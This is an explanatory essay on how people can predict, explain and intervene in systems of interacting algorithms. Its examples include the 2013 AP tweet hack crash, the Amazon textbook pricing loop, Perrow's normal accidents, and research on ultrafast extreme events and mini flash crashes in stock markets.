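# Human Understanding of Interacting Algorithms in Financial Markets, Social Media and Cyber Security

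## What does it mean to understand a system of interacting algorithms?

Interacting algorithms are computer programs whose outputs become one another's inputs, either directly or through people and prices. Stock markets, social media feeds, and the attack and defence of computer networks all depend on them. In all three, the programs are too numerous, and often too fast, for a person to follow. Here, understanding such a system means being able to predict what it will do, explain what it did, or change it with a foreseeable result. How much of this ability people have, and how much safe operation requires, is disputed.

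One short episode involved all three domains. On 23 April 2013, a false post appeared on the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) gives the time as 1:07:50 pm in New York. Intruders had taken over the account after phishing attempts (messages that trick staff into giving up passwords) on AP's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell about 1 per cent, from 14,697 to 14,554. The Associated Press (2013) issued its denial at 1:12 pm, and MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) reported that the index recovered fully within seven minutes.

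Accounts differ on how fast the tweet spread and how much value the market lost. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account, while *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), a modelling paper on how traders influence one another, reports the same number in under a minute. For the S&P 500, a broader index, WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives a loss of $121 billion, and KQED, citing Reuters, gives $136.5 billion. MIT Technology Review's figure of $180 billion is simply 1 per cent of the $18 trillion at which it valued all US companies. These were paper losses that lasted minutes, and Gandel found it hard to tell who had really lost money.

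### An order book, a feed and an alert

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker routes an investor's order to an exchange or another trading venue. The exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nobody matches it. A market order trades at once against the best offers in the book. Suppose the best bid for a share is $99.99, good for 500 shares, and the best offer to sell is $100.01. A trader who must sell 2,000 shares immediately gets $99.99 for the first 500 and less for the rest, and the price drops. If the book had held bids for 5,000 shares at $99.99, the price would not have moved. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

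Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that keep offers on both sides of the book and hope to earn the two-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread. They risk losing money when an offer goes stale. If bad news arrives and a market maker's bid is still at $99.99, faster traders will sell to it at a price that is already too high. Citadel (2020), which has a commercial interest in the matter, explains that market makers widen their spreads when this risk is higher, and reduce the risk by constantly cancelling and replacing their orders; some cancel the vast majority of the orders they enter. Programs do most of this trading, and when they place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less, it is called high-frequency trading.

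Bad news can thin an order book before anyone has sold much, because each market maker withdraws to protect itself. The same amount of selling then moves the price further. *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (The Fiscal Times, 2013) reports that traders in bond futures saw the spread widen sharply when the AP tweet went out. A flash crash is a very large fall that mostly reverses within minutes, as on 6 May 2010. The AP episode was similar but milder. An ultrafast extreme event is smaller in scope and much faster than a flash crash. It is a large move in one direction, in a single stock, that lasts less than about 1.5 seconds.

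A feed-ranking algorithm decides which posts a social media user sees and in what order. Typically it gathers hundreds or thousands of candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to click on, answer or share each one, combines these estimates into a score and sorts the posts by it. The user's response then becomes data for later estimates. Users rarely see any of this, so they form folk theories, which are informal beliefs about how the algorithm works. In April 2013 Twitter still showed most people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first, so ranking probably did little to spread the AP rumour, which was carried by retweets. Some retweets come from automated accounts, or bots. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues noted in *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) that bots can make misleading posts more visible, while automatic trading systems have no means of checking facts.

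In computer security the corresponding unit is the alert. Software on an organisation's machines, mail servers and network records events such as logins, opened attachments and outgoing connections. Detection rules and statistical models compare those events with known attack patterns, or with what is normal for that user, and raise an alert when something matches or looks odd. An analyst in the security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's networks, then decides whether the alert is a false alarm and, if it is not, locks the account or isolates the machine. A stricter threshold keeps the analyst from being overwhelmed with alerts but misses more attacks. Stolen passwords are especially hard to detect because the login is valid. Sometimes nobody is watching when an attack happens. When intruders took over Skype's Twitter account on a New Year's Day, its owners needed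 more than two hours to remove the intruders' message, which *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) attributes to the holiday. Attackers and defenders also increasingly use AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

### Predicting, explaining and intervening

People who claim to understand such a system, or complain that nobody does, may have different abilities and different objects in mind. The object could be one algorithm, an interaction between several, or a system-level outcome, meaning a result such as a crash that no single part was built to produce. Each combination of ability and object corresponds to a question about the AP case.

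| | Predict | Explain | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One algorithm** (a program that scores news text) | How negative a score will it give this post? | Which words produced the score? | What change would make it wait for a second source? |
| **An interaction** (sellers and market makers) | How will market makers' programs respond to sudden selling? | Did people or programs sell first? | Would slower cancellation keep more bids in the book? |
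| **A system-level outcome** (the fall in the index) | How far will prices fall, and for how long? | Why 1 per cent, and why the recovery? | Would a trading halt shorten the fall or deepen it? |

The top row is the easiest. Gandel described how the news services of Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters turned articles into numbers for trading programs by tagging individual words, giving each a sentiment rank and adding up the ranks. Anyone with the word list could work out that "explosions" and "injured" would score badly, but not how far the market would fall, because that depended on how many other firms sold and how many bids remained.

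Prediction without explanation is also possible. Almost a year before the tweet, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, wrote that a fake story planted by hackers on a major media site, together with retweeting bots, would cause a market crash. This was a very good forecast of the kind of event, but it gave no date or size, and a trader could not have used it at 1:08 pm to predict what would happen by 1:10. Agent-based simulation attempts the same sort of forecast more systematically. Many programmed participants interact in a computer model, and the researcher observes the overall result.

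The AP case has been explained unevenly. The break-in is fairly clear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* (2016) gives a step-by-step account of an alleged conspiracy in support of the Syrian government, in which members used targeted phishing to steal passwords and hijack accounts. No trial has tested the case against the two main suspects, who were still at large when The Washington Times (2018) reported their indictment.

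Nobody has even established who sold first when prices fell. Eric Hunsader, founder of the market-data firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, so he concluded that people made the first trades and that programs built to follow the market then joined the selling. R&D World, presenting research by the media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, said instead that programs that scan the internet for market-moving content started the selling. Karppi and Crawford were more cautious in the abstract of their paper *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, writing that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the code make causal claims difficult.

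Hunsader's timing is the best evidence available, and it counts against a program that trades immediately on a single post. It does not rule out one that waits for retweets to accumulate, which would also take some seconds. The cause of the recovery is no clearer. BuzzFeed News' *How Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy* relayed the view that the algorithms had recognised the fake and corrected course, while the Fiscal Times report credited traders who began to doubt the tweet. To choose between these accounts, an investigator would need an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did what, covering the programs' inputs as well as their trades. A post-hoc explanation, an account of one model's decision produced afterwards by a separate method, would help with the first row of the table but perhaps not much with the rows below it.

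People can intervene in a system without being able to explain or predict its behavior. Paul Sacks, a gold trader in New York, told Reuters that as soon as gold "started acting a little weird" he pulled all his bids and offers, because he wanted to know why. He had no explanation or forecast, but he could be sure that withdrawing would prevent losses on new trades. However, each trader who withdraws leaves less liquidity for everyone else. Economists call it herding when many participants take the same action at once because they share signals, models or rules. Herding is one reason why control over the parts of a system does not guarantee control over the whole.

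Regulators and firms have built this sort of blunt action into their systems through circuit breakers and kill switches, which don't require anyone to diagnose the problem first. A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits trading when a price moves beyond a set threshold. A kill switch immediately stops the automated activity of one firm or one system.

Speed matters here too, though the AP case is weaker evidence of this than some have claimed. Karppi (2015), in *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*, used it to argue that people cannot respond to systems that act so much faster than they do. But within a few minutes that afternoon, customers rang their brokers, Sacks withdrew, and AP published a denial. Karppi's other example supports the argument better. On 28 April 2015 the analytics firm Selerity tweeted Twitter's earnings before their official release, and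 Twitter's shares plunged six seconds later. The tweet was accurate, so checking facts would not have prevented the fall.

### Whose understanding?

Who is supposed to understand the system also matters. An operator, such as a trading firm, a platform or a security team, can read its own code, inspect its logs and switch its system off, but it cannot read its rivals' code. It may therefore understand its own algorithm very well but understand very little about how that algorithm interacts with others.

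Outside investigators and regulators are in nearly the opposite position. They can demand and compare records from many firms, which no operator can do, but only after the event. An SEC official describing the inquiry into the 2010 crash said staff had to examine the underlying order books and trading patterns to learn how and why prices fell so fast. After the AP tweet, SEC commissioner Dan Gallagher told Reuters it was important "to understand what happened", by which he meant explaining the event, a different kind of understanding from the one a trader needed at 1:09 pm.

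Affected users, including readers of a feed and savers whose fund happened to trade in those minutes, see only the post or the price, but they can sometimes work out what is happening. Within 60 seconds of the AP tweet, several Twitter users were already asking whether it was real or the work of hackers, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). They suspected the right cause without access to any code. The tweet could also be checked against AP's own news wire, where the story never ran, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted. But the doubts spread more slowly than the rumour. The University of Michigan's *Rumor-detection software IDs disputed claims on Twitter* (2015) describes the rumour as already viral two seconds after an AP employee first denied it and two minutes before the official denial.

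### Studying algorithms from outside

The 2010 crash pushed researchers towards these questions because it was a system-level event and, unusually, they had the records to study it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used audit-trail data on individual transactions in the futures market where a large automated selling program was running. Regulators continued to study these questions for a decade, and the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of unusual stress worse.

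*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) made a broader proposal, for a science that would study algorithms as ethologists study animals, by observing their behaviour in the environments where they operate. One reason was that companies keep code and training data secret, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. Another was that even when source code is available, it can be insufficient to predict what a program will do, because behaviour also depends on other programs and on an environment that the algorithm may itself be changing.

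They borrowed their questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who held that a full account of a behaviour covers its mechanism, development, function and evolution. For a trading program, mechanism is the rule or calculation that triggers a sale. Development is how the program acquired that rule, whether from a programmer or through reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a strategy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Function is why the behaviour persists. For example, firms copy strategies that make money, and sites that do not maximise engagement may lose out to those that do. Evolution covers the design choices that later programs inherit from earlier ones.

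An engineer is least likely to ask the question about function, but it bears directly on the AP case. Hunsader expected the crash to speed up the development of news-reading programs, because traders had seen how far a tweet could move prices. On his view, each episode increases the incentive to build such programs, regardless of what anyone learns about their code.

Rahwan and colleagues also distinguished between individual machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems of machines and people. The AP episode belongs with the hybrids, which they considered among the hardest to study. They looked to the behavioural sciences for methods such as randomised experiments, causal inference from observation, and population statistics. They acknowledged that an experiment on a live platform can harm ordinary users, and that reverse-engineering an algorithm may break the platform's terms of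 service.

The comparison with animals is weaker in markets, because an outsider watching an order book cannot see which program sent each order, whereas an ethologist can usually tell which bird is singing. The proposal still leaves room for studying code. The 2019 paper keeps mechanism as one of its four questions and calls for more work on making models interpretable, although Cebrian and Rahwan wrote in an essay for Nautilus that the field need not appeal to a machine's internal mechanisms.

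Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, extended the programme to groups in which many people and many machines influence one another. Their review uses selected examples rather than a systematic literature search, and it leaves out recommender systems, which it treats as infrastructure, so it is less useful on feed ranking than on markets and bots. Its central claim, still the clearest statement of the problem, is that machines tend to behave more predictably and persistently than people, yet the collective outcome cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the machines or the people alone.

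## Why do simple algorithms become hard to understand once they interact?

Two programs with one line of arithmetic each can produce a result that neither owner wanted or expected. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a member of his Berkeley biology lab looked on Amazon in spring 2011 for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

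He worked out the sellers' rules by reloading the page for several days. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, doubling them roughly every three rounds. Nobody in the lab saw how the climb began, but a climb from $100 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April would have taken about 52 rounds.

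Each rule makes commercial sense. profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to win orders at a price high enough to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. Either rule would have set a sensible price against a rival whose price was fixed. When the two rules respond to each other, prices climb without limit if the product of their factors is above 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have pushed the product above 1, so neither seller could have found the fault by inspecting its own rule.

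An outsider could understand this system unusually well, since both prices were public and the factors linking them never changed. Applying those factors to the first price the lab saw gives, to within two dollars, the $3,536,675.57 that appeared at the end of the second day. Bringing the prices down was also easy. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. But that was still 1.27 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, and the climb would have begun again unless profnath had changed its own rule.

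This didn't require speed. In financial markets people often can't react in time, but here they had all day between price changes, and the price still reached eight figures.

### Feedback, shared inputs and adaptation

Feedback occurs when the effect of a program's action returns to it as an input. In the Amazon case the effect came back larger each time, but it can also come back smaller. For example, a program that buys whatever looks too cheap pushes the price up, which removes the reason for buying. Whether a loop amplifies or damps a change depends on all the rules in it, so reading one rule isn't enough to tell. Feedback also makes it hard to single out a cause. Neither bookseller can be identified as the one who caused the rise, because each price was both a cause and an effect of the other.

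Feedback loops on social media are longer and include people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe how automated accounts on Twitter skew the recommendation system and so affect which posts become popular. Real users respond to those posts, and their responses feed back into the ranking.

Programs can also move together without responding to one another. Take the order book described earlier, with bids for 5,000 shares at $99.99, and suppose that ten firms each have a program that sells 1,000 shares when a certain news item appears. Each firm tests its program and finds that the sale does not move the price. When the item appears, the programs sell 10,000 shares at once, and half of those shares can be sold only to lower bids. Each test was accurate, but only for a day on which the other nine firms did not sell. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that high-frequency programs mostly react alike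 to the same public information, so their strategies are less diverse than those of human traders and their actions are more correlated. Afterwards it can be hard to tell a common reaction to news from a chain reaction among programs, because the trades look much the same.

Interacting algorithms are even harder to understand when their rules change in response to rivals. The Amazon sellers' rules stayed fixed, and Eisen and the people he talked to could predict prices to the fifth significant digit. They began to wonder how to exploit these predictions, but anyone who did so would have given the sellers a reason to change their rules, and the predictions would have stopped working. This happens routinely in trading. In The Conversation, the sociologist Christian Borch describes programs that try to work out whether a set of orders comes from a single rival program and what that program will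 do next. Designers disguise other programs to prevent this. Some programs place large orders and quickly cancel them to trick a rival into betting the wrong way. What a firm learned about its competitors last month may therefore be out of date, or based on orders meant to mislead it. Programs that learn their own strategies add to the problem, and some have learned in simulations to keep prices high without communicating.

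### Split ownership and the number of combinations

Anyone who compared two public prices could see the Amazon loop, but trading firms conceal much more. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) discusses stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a holding once its losses pass a set level and which other firms cannot see until the price reaches that level. Suppose three firms have orders that trigger at $99, $98 and $97, and each sale pushes the price down by a dollar. Each firm knows only its own order, so only someone with all three firms' instructions could see that a fall to $99 will continue to $96.

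Regulation tends to follow the same boundaries between firms. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes regulators for placing duties such as order limits, testing and monitoring on individual firms, and for often assuming that a single component directly causes trouble in the whole market. This criticism fits the ten news-driven sellers, all of whom would pass an inspection. It is weaker when the fault begins inside one firm, as it did at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. In August 2012, dormant code there sent out millions of mistaken orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

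Giving a regulator everybody's code would not be enough either, because there are too many combinations to test. Twenty algorithms form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more (2²⁰ subsets, minus the empty one and the twenty with a single algorithm). Testing every group for one second would take about 12 days. With forty algorithms it would take about 35,000 years, and each test would cover only one set of market conditions. More than 15,000 traders were active in the stock-index futures market at the centre of the 2010 crash, which makes over 112 million pairs, without counting larger groups.

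These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty. Many groups of programs will behave just as their members do in pairs, and programs in an order book affect one another mainly through prices and quantities, so a modeller can often study how each one responds to the book rather than to every other program. But there are still too many combinations to test them all, so testers have to choose which ones matter, and they may choose wrongly.

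Variety among algorithms makes a system harder to describe, but it can also make the system safer. Wikipedia depends on many bots that repair pages and detect vandalism, most of them built on simple rules. When the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG went out of service, other bots and human editors eventually caught up with its work, though more slowly, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues. They could do this without a complete account of how all the bots interact. Tsvetkova and colleagues also warn that similar information sources, speeds and goals can lead to flash crashes. A market of near-identical programs might be easier to describe than Wikipedia's mix of bots, but also more likely to fail all at once.

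### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), based on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties together make a system prone to serious accidents. One is complex interaction, meaning unplanned sequences of events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the output of one part goes straight into the next, with so little slack that people have hardly any time or room to intervene. Perrow thought that a system with both properties will have accidents sooner or later however well people run it, which is why he called them normal. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest, and they can make operators overconfident.

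The algorithms in the Amazon loop interacted unexpectedly, but there was plenty of slack, and a seller could end the loop by cutting a price. Stock markets have much less slack. Min and Borch point out that US shares trade on thirteen national exchanges and more than forty other venues, and that trading programs link them all by watching prices on one and acting on another.

On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public data ran late, and many firms' programs detected that two sources of prices disagreed. The programs stopped trading, as designed. This safeguard is prudent for one firm with doubtful data, but together the pauses drained liquidity from a falling market. How much they contributed to the crash is disputed. According to the official report, they did not have a dominant role, but later researchers considered the data problem critical.

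A rival school of thought is more hopeful. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that had run dangerous technology for long periods with very few failures. They credited habits such as reporting small faults and letting the most expert person, rather than the most senior, handle an incident. Min and Borch found similar habits at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that the firm's network provider had laid far apart to prevent such an accident. The firm's program could go on trading from a server beside the exchange in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer watch it closely enough. Within 30 minutes they had tried a slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate, and used the kill switch.

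Tyler's staff, like the gold trader who withdrew after the AP tweet, protected themselves without being able to predict the market. This supports the view that safe operation doesn't depend on full understanding. But this is only one firm, and an unusually careful one. If many firms had made the same choice at once, they could have done harm, as in 2010. Min and Borch conclude that careful firms are necessary but that regulators must also deal with the connections between firms.

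Perrow's theory also leaves open how bad a normal accident will be. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues that every flash crash up to the time of writing had reversed within minutes without bringing the system close to breakdown, unlike the financial crisis of 2008. Perrow denied that 2008 was a normal accident and blamed wrongdoing by financiers. On that record, the theory accounts for a kind of market failure that has so far been brief, but it does not guarantee that the next one will be brief too.

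### Opaque programs and opaque interactions

Interacting programs are even harder to understand when each program is hard to read on its own. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, warns that groups of interacting AI agents risk becoming "two-layered black boxes". The first layer is each agent's internal workings. The second is the system of interactions, in which an investigator has to establish which agent began a harmful act and how it spread. The usual way to identify a cause is to change one thing and compare the result with an unchanged case. When agents influence one another, the change also affects the comparison group, and feedback makes it harder to tell which event caused which.

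Campedelli makes a theoretical argument about a risk and does not measure how opaque any working system is. In the bookselling case, both programs were as transparent as a program can be, but their interaction still surprised their owners, which suggests that a readable model does not guarantee a readable system. However, an outsider with both price series worked out the interaction within days, so how opaque an interaction is depends a good deal on who can see the records.

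Tsvetkova and colleagues judged in 2024 that the algorithms in current human-machine systems were "relatively simple" and that few used sophisticated machine learning. This was an informed judgement rather than a count, but Min and Borch similarly say that most trading algorithms still followed instructions written by people. If so, inscrutable AI does not explain why financial markets have been hard to understand.

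In his essay for The Conversation, Borch reports that programmers readily admit that their algorithms behave unpredictably, as if in a mob, once they interact with others. He and his colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. Trading firms have an interest in appearing reliable, which makes the admission more credible, although blaming the market is also a convenient excuse. The comparison with a mob is a little misleading, because a person in a crowd may abandon his usual rules, whereas a conventional trading program keeps following its code exactly. Its behavior is unexpected because the programmer did not foresee the sequence of inputs that other programs would send it.

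That may be changing. The University of Copenhagen's publicity (2026) for Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding* describes trading systems that learn from markets and are growing more opaque "even to their designers". Both of Campedelli's layers would be opaque in such systems.

### When the whole is easier to predict than its parts

A whole system is often easier to predict than its parts. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn down this year, but it can estimate the total claims quite well because individual surprises largely cancel out.

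Unpredictable trades by many programs largely cancel out when the programs act independently. Suppose each of n programs buys or sells an unpredictable amount with standard deviation σ, and the amounts traded by any two programs have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]. With σ at 100 shares and 10,000 independent programs, the average typically differs from its expected value by only 1 share. If the correlation is 0.2, perhaps because the programs read the same news, the typical difference is about 45 shares, and adding another million programs will hardly reduce it. Amplifying feedback is worse because it enlarges unexpected changes. Aggregates are therefore easiest to predict when the parts act fairly independently, the feedback is damping, and the rules are stable, but these conditions are most likely to fail in a crash, when the forecast matters most.

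The answer also depends on how exact a prediction one wants. *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* (Hilbert and Darmon, 2020) examined almost a billion trades in eight currency pairs from 2007 to 2017. It measured uncertainty about the bid-ask spread in bits, which are roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value. For the euro against the Australian dollar, the spread became easier to predict roughly but harder to predict exactly. When spreads were sorted into 20 broad bands, uncertainty fell from 2.86 bits in early 2007 to 1.72 in late 2017. Finer bands added no uncertainty in 2007, when traders mostly kept to round numbers, but added 2.18 bits in 2017.

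Across the eight pairs, more algorithmic trading was associated with the same pattern. Hilbert and Darmon measured algorithmic trading only indirectly, some of their estimates were borderline significant, and they do not claim to have shown that the programs caused the change. Each of their measures also summarises two months of spreads, so the results are better evidence about ordinary trading than about the rare minutes in which many programs sell together.

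## What happens in markets faster than a person can react?

Share prices sometimes jump or drop too quickly for anyone watching to respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched for such moves in stock prices from several exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011. They used data from Nanex, whose founder, Hunsader, was a co-author. To qualify, a price had to tick at least ten times in one direction before ticking back and change by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. The researchers found 18,520 of these ultrafast extreme events, or about 14 per trading day.

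Two examples each lasted 25 milliseconds. On 4 November 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14 per cent in 20 downward ticks, and on 1 October 2010, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26 per cent in 31 upward ticks. Both prices soon reversed most of the move.

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and a typical motorist takes about 1,000 milliseconds to notice something and act on it. Someone with a stop button could therefore interrupt a crash that lasted several seconds, but not one that lasted 25 milliseconds.

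Johnson and colleagues also claimed that the events change in kind at about the speed of human reactions. Over longer periods, large price changes roughly follow a power law, meaning each doubling in size makes a change rarer by the same factor. In *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government's Foresight programme, Johnson and Zhao tested whether the ultrafast events do the same. Their measure of fit runs from 0 to 1, and a low value counts against the power law. For events longer than 1 second, it was 0.974 for crashes and 0.912 for upward spikes. For events shorter than 1 second, they found no evidence of a power law. The change began at about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. Johnson and colleagues suggested that people react faster to falls because most investors own shares and see a fall as dangerous.

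Short events were also more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. In the journal version of the paper, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) interpreted these findings as a transition to an "all-machine phase" of the market, which begins where people can no longer intervene.

The change in the statistics was observed, but the absence of people was inferred from a match between the timescale of that change and human reaction times. The match is fairly loose, since a change anywhere between 650 and 1,000 milliseconds would have agreed with some human reaction time. Some of the contrast between short and long events may also arise because long events are much rarer, and a power law is harder to reject in a small sample. Reaction times also limit only people who respond to an event.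 A person can start one by sending a large order, or contribute to it through an order left in the book an hour earlier.

### The crowding model

Johnson and colleagues explained the transition with a deliberately simple agent-based simulation. N agents, who may be people or programs, watch the last m price movements and note only whether each was up or down. A strategy is a table that gives whether to buy or sell for every possible history of m movements. With m = 2 there are four histories and 16 possible tables. Many of these tables are nearly the same, so the important ones form a smaller set of 2^(m+1) clearly different strategies, any two of which disagree on either half of the histories or all of them.

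Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and at each step uses the one with the best recent score. If none has done well enough, the agent sits out. The price then moves in proportion to the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. A strategy gains a point if it would have put the agent in the minority and loses one otherwise. This rule suits short-term trading. In Johnson and Zhao's example, the advertised price is 10. An agent who buys when most others sell pays 9, sells at 10 and gains 1, but an agent who buys with the majority pays 11 and loses 1.

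The outcome depends on whether there are more agents or more strategies. Write K for 2^(m+1). If N is larger than K, several agents share each strategy without knowing it and act as a crowd. For agents with two strategies each, the standard deviation σ of the price movements is then at least

σ = N × √[(1 − 1/K²) / 3K]

and at most √2 times that. If N is smaller than K, few agents share a strategy, and

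σ ≈ √[N × (1 − N/K)].

The table applies the formulas to a short memory and a long one, using the lower bound for the crowded market.

| Memory m | Strategies K | Agents N | Typical price movement σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 101 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 202 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 101 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 202 | 13.5 |

With 16 strategies, there are about six agents per strategy. Adding another 101 agents enlarges the existing crowds, so the fluctuations double. With 2,048 strategies, the agents behave almost like independent coin-tossers, whose fluctuations (σ) would be √101, or about 10. Doubling the number of agents then raises the fluctuations by a factor of only about 1.4, because most of the extra orders cancel out. Neither formula is reliable near the boundary between these cases. For example, the second gives zero fluctuation when the number of agents (N) equals the number of strategies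 (K).

Crowding can also produce a crash without any news. Suppose m = 3 and the last three movements were all down. If the rule in the highest-scoring strategies is to sell after three falls, their users sell and the price falls again. The last three movements are still all down, so the same users sell again. These strategies lose a point with each fall because the sellers were in the majority, and the run stops when the strategies have lost their lead. At 2 milliseconds per step, a lead of ten points would produce a crash lasting about 20 milliseconds. If strategies that buy after three rises have built up a similar lead, the price can rebound in the same way.

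In principle, an observer could predict how long a crash will last by counting past outcomes, and could prevent it by adding a few agents with opposing strategies. Johnson and colleagues left testing these predictions on real markets to future work. The most effective version of their remedy also requires knowing how many agents hold each strategy, which trading firms try hard to hide.

The model omits outside news, and its agents all act at the same times and watch the same short price history. Its weakest step is the link to real time. Johnson and colleagues argued that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and use little memory, so K is small, whereas people use a great variety of strategies, so K is large. This is plausible, but nobody counted the strategies in use on either timescale. Johnson and Zhao acknowledged that the model's agreement with the data does not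 prove it correct, and they called the cause of the transition an open problem.

### Routing rules, large orders and thin books

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, traced most of these events to a regulation. They used Nanex's definition and studied the four months with the most events, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They found 5,140 events, or 27.75 per cent of all those reported for 2006 to 2011. That implies a total of about 18,520, which matches Johnson's, so the two groups were almost certainly explaining the same events.

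US rules forbid an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B both have bids for 500 shares at $99.99. B also has bids for 10,000 shares at $99.98, but A's next bids are for only 1,500 at $99.50 and 2,500 at $99.00. A trader in a hurry to sell 5,000 shares can use an intermarket sweep order, which sends 500 shares to B to satisfy the rule and the other 4,500 to A at the same moment. The price on A drops by almost 1 per cent, even though B still has bids for 10,000 shares at $99.98.

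Golub and colleagues attributed 67.85 per cent of the events to sweep orders. Another 4.64 per cent arose when an exchange automatically sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere and filled the rest from its own thin book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51 per cent. In one case, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell $1.89, or 1.6 per cent, in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately returned to their previous level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, all but the first marked as sweep orders.

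Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common, whereas a rule such as the restriction on short selling affects only falls. That argument does not count against Golub's explanation, since the routing rule applies to both buying and selling. But high-frequency traders may still be responsible even if Golub's explanation is right. Ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders, and Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency firms probably sent most of those involved. The mark on an order shows how the trader sent it but not why, so a sweep could itself be one program's response to another.

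Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 crashes and spikes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008 to see whether such events require rapid interaction between programs. Only programs could send many small orders within milliseconds, but a person could send one large order that causes most of the price change. In 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes, the best quoted price jumped by at least 0.5 per cent in one step, which the paper attributes to a single market order. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one jump was enough to pass the 0.8 per cent threshold.

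This is good evidence that most events don't need a feedback loop. It doesn't show that people caused them, because programs send large orders too. The time stamps were accurate only to one second, and a quote can also jump when someone cancels the orders behind it.

Cancelled orders are central to the account in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), which comes from the same research group. The study covered 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 stocks in both samples. Using Nanex's definition, it found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines accounted for 444 of the 2021 events on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back.

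Henrichs and colleagues found three signs of thin liquidity. On average, the bid-ask spread was already widening before an event began. The largest jumps in the quotes tended to follow small amounts of trading, as one would expect if the order book was nearly empty. And most events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 am or just after it closed at 4 pm, when traders cancel many orders and the book is filling or emptying. Henrichs and colleagues think that cancellations leave a gap in the book and that a market order then executes at a price beyond it. This can happen whether people or programs cancel and send the orders.

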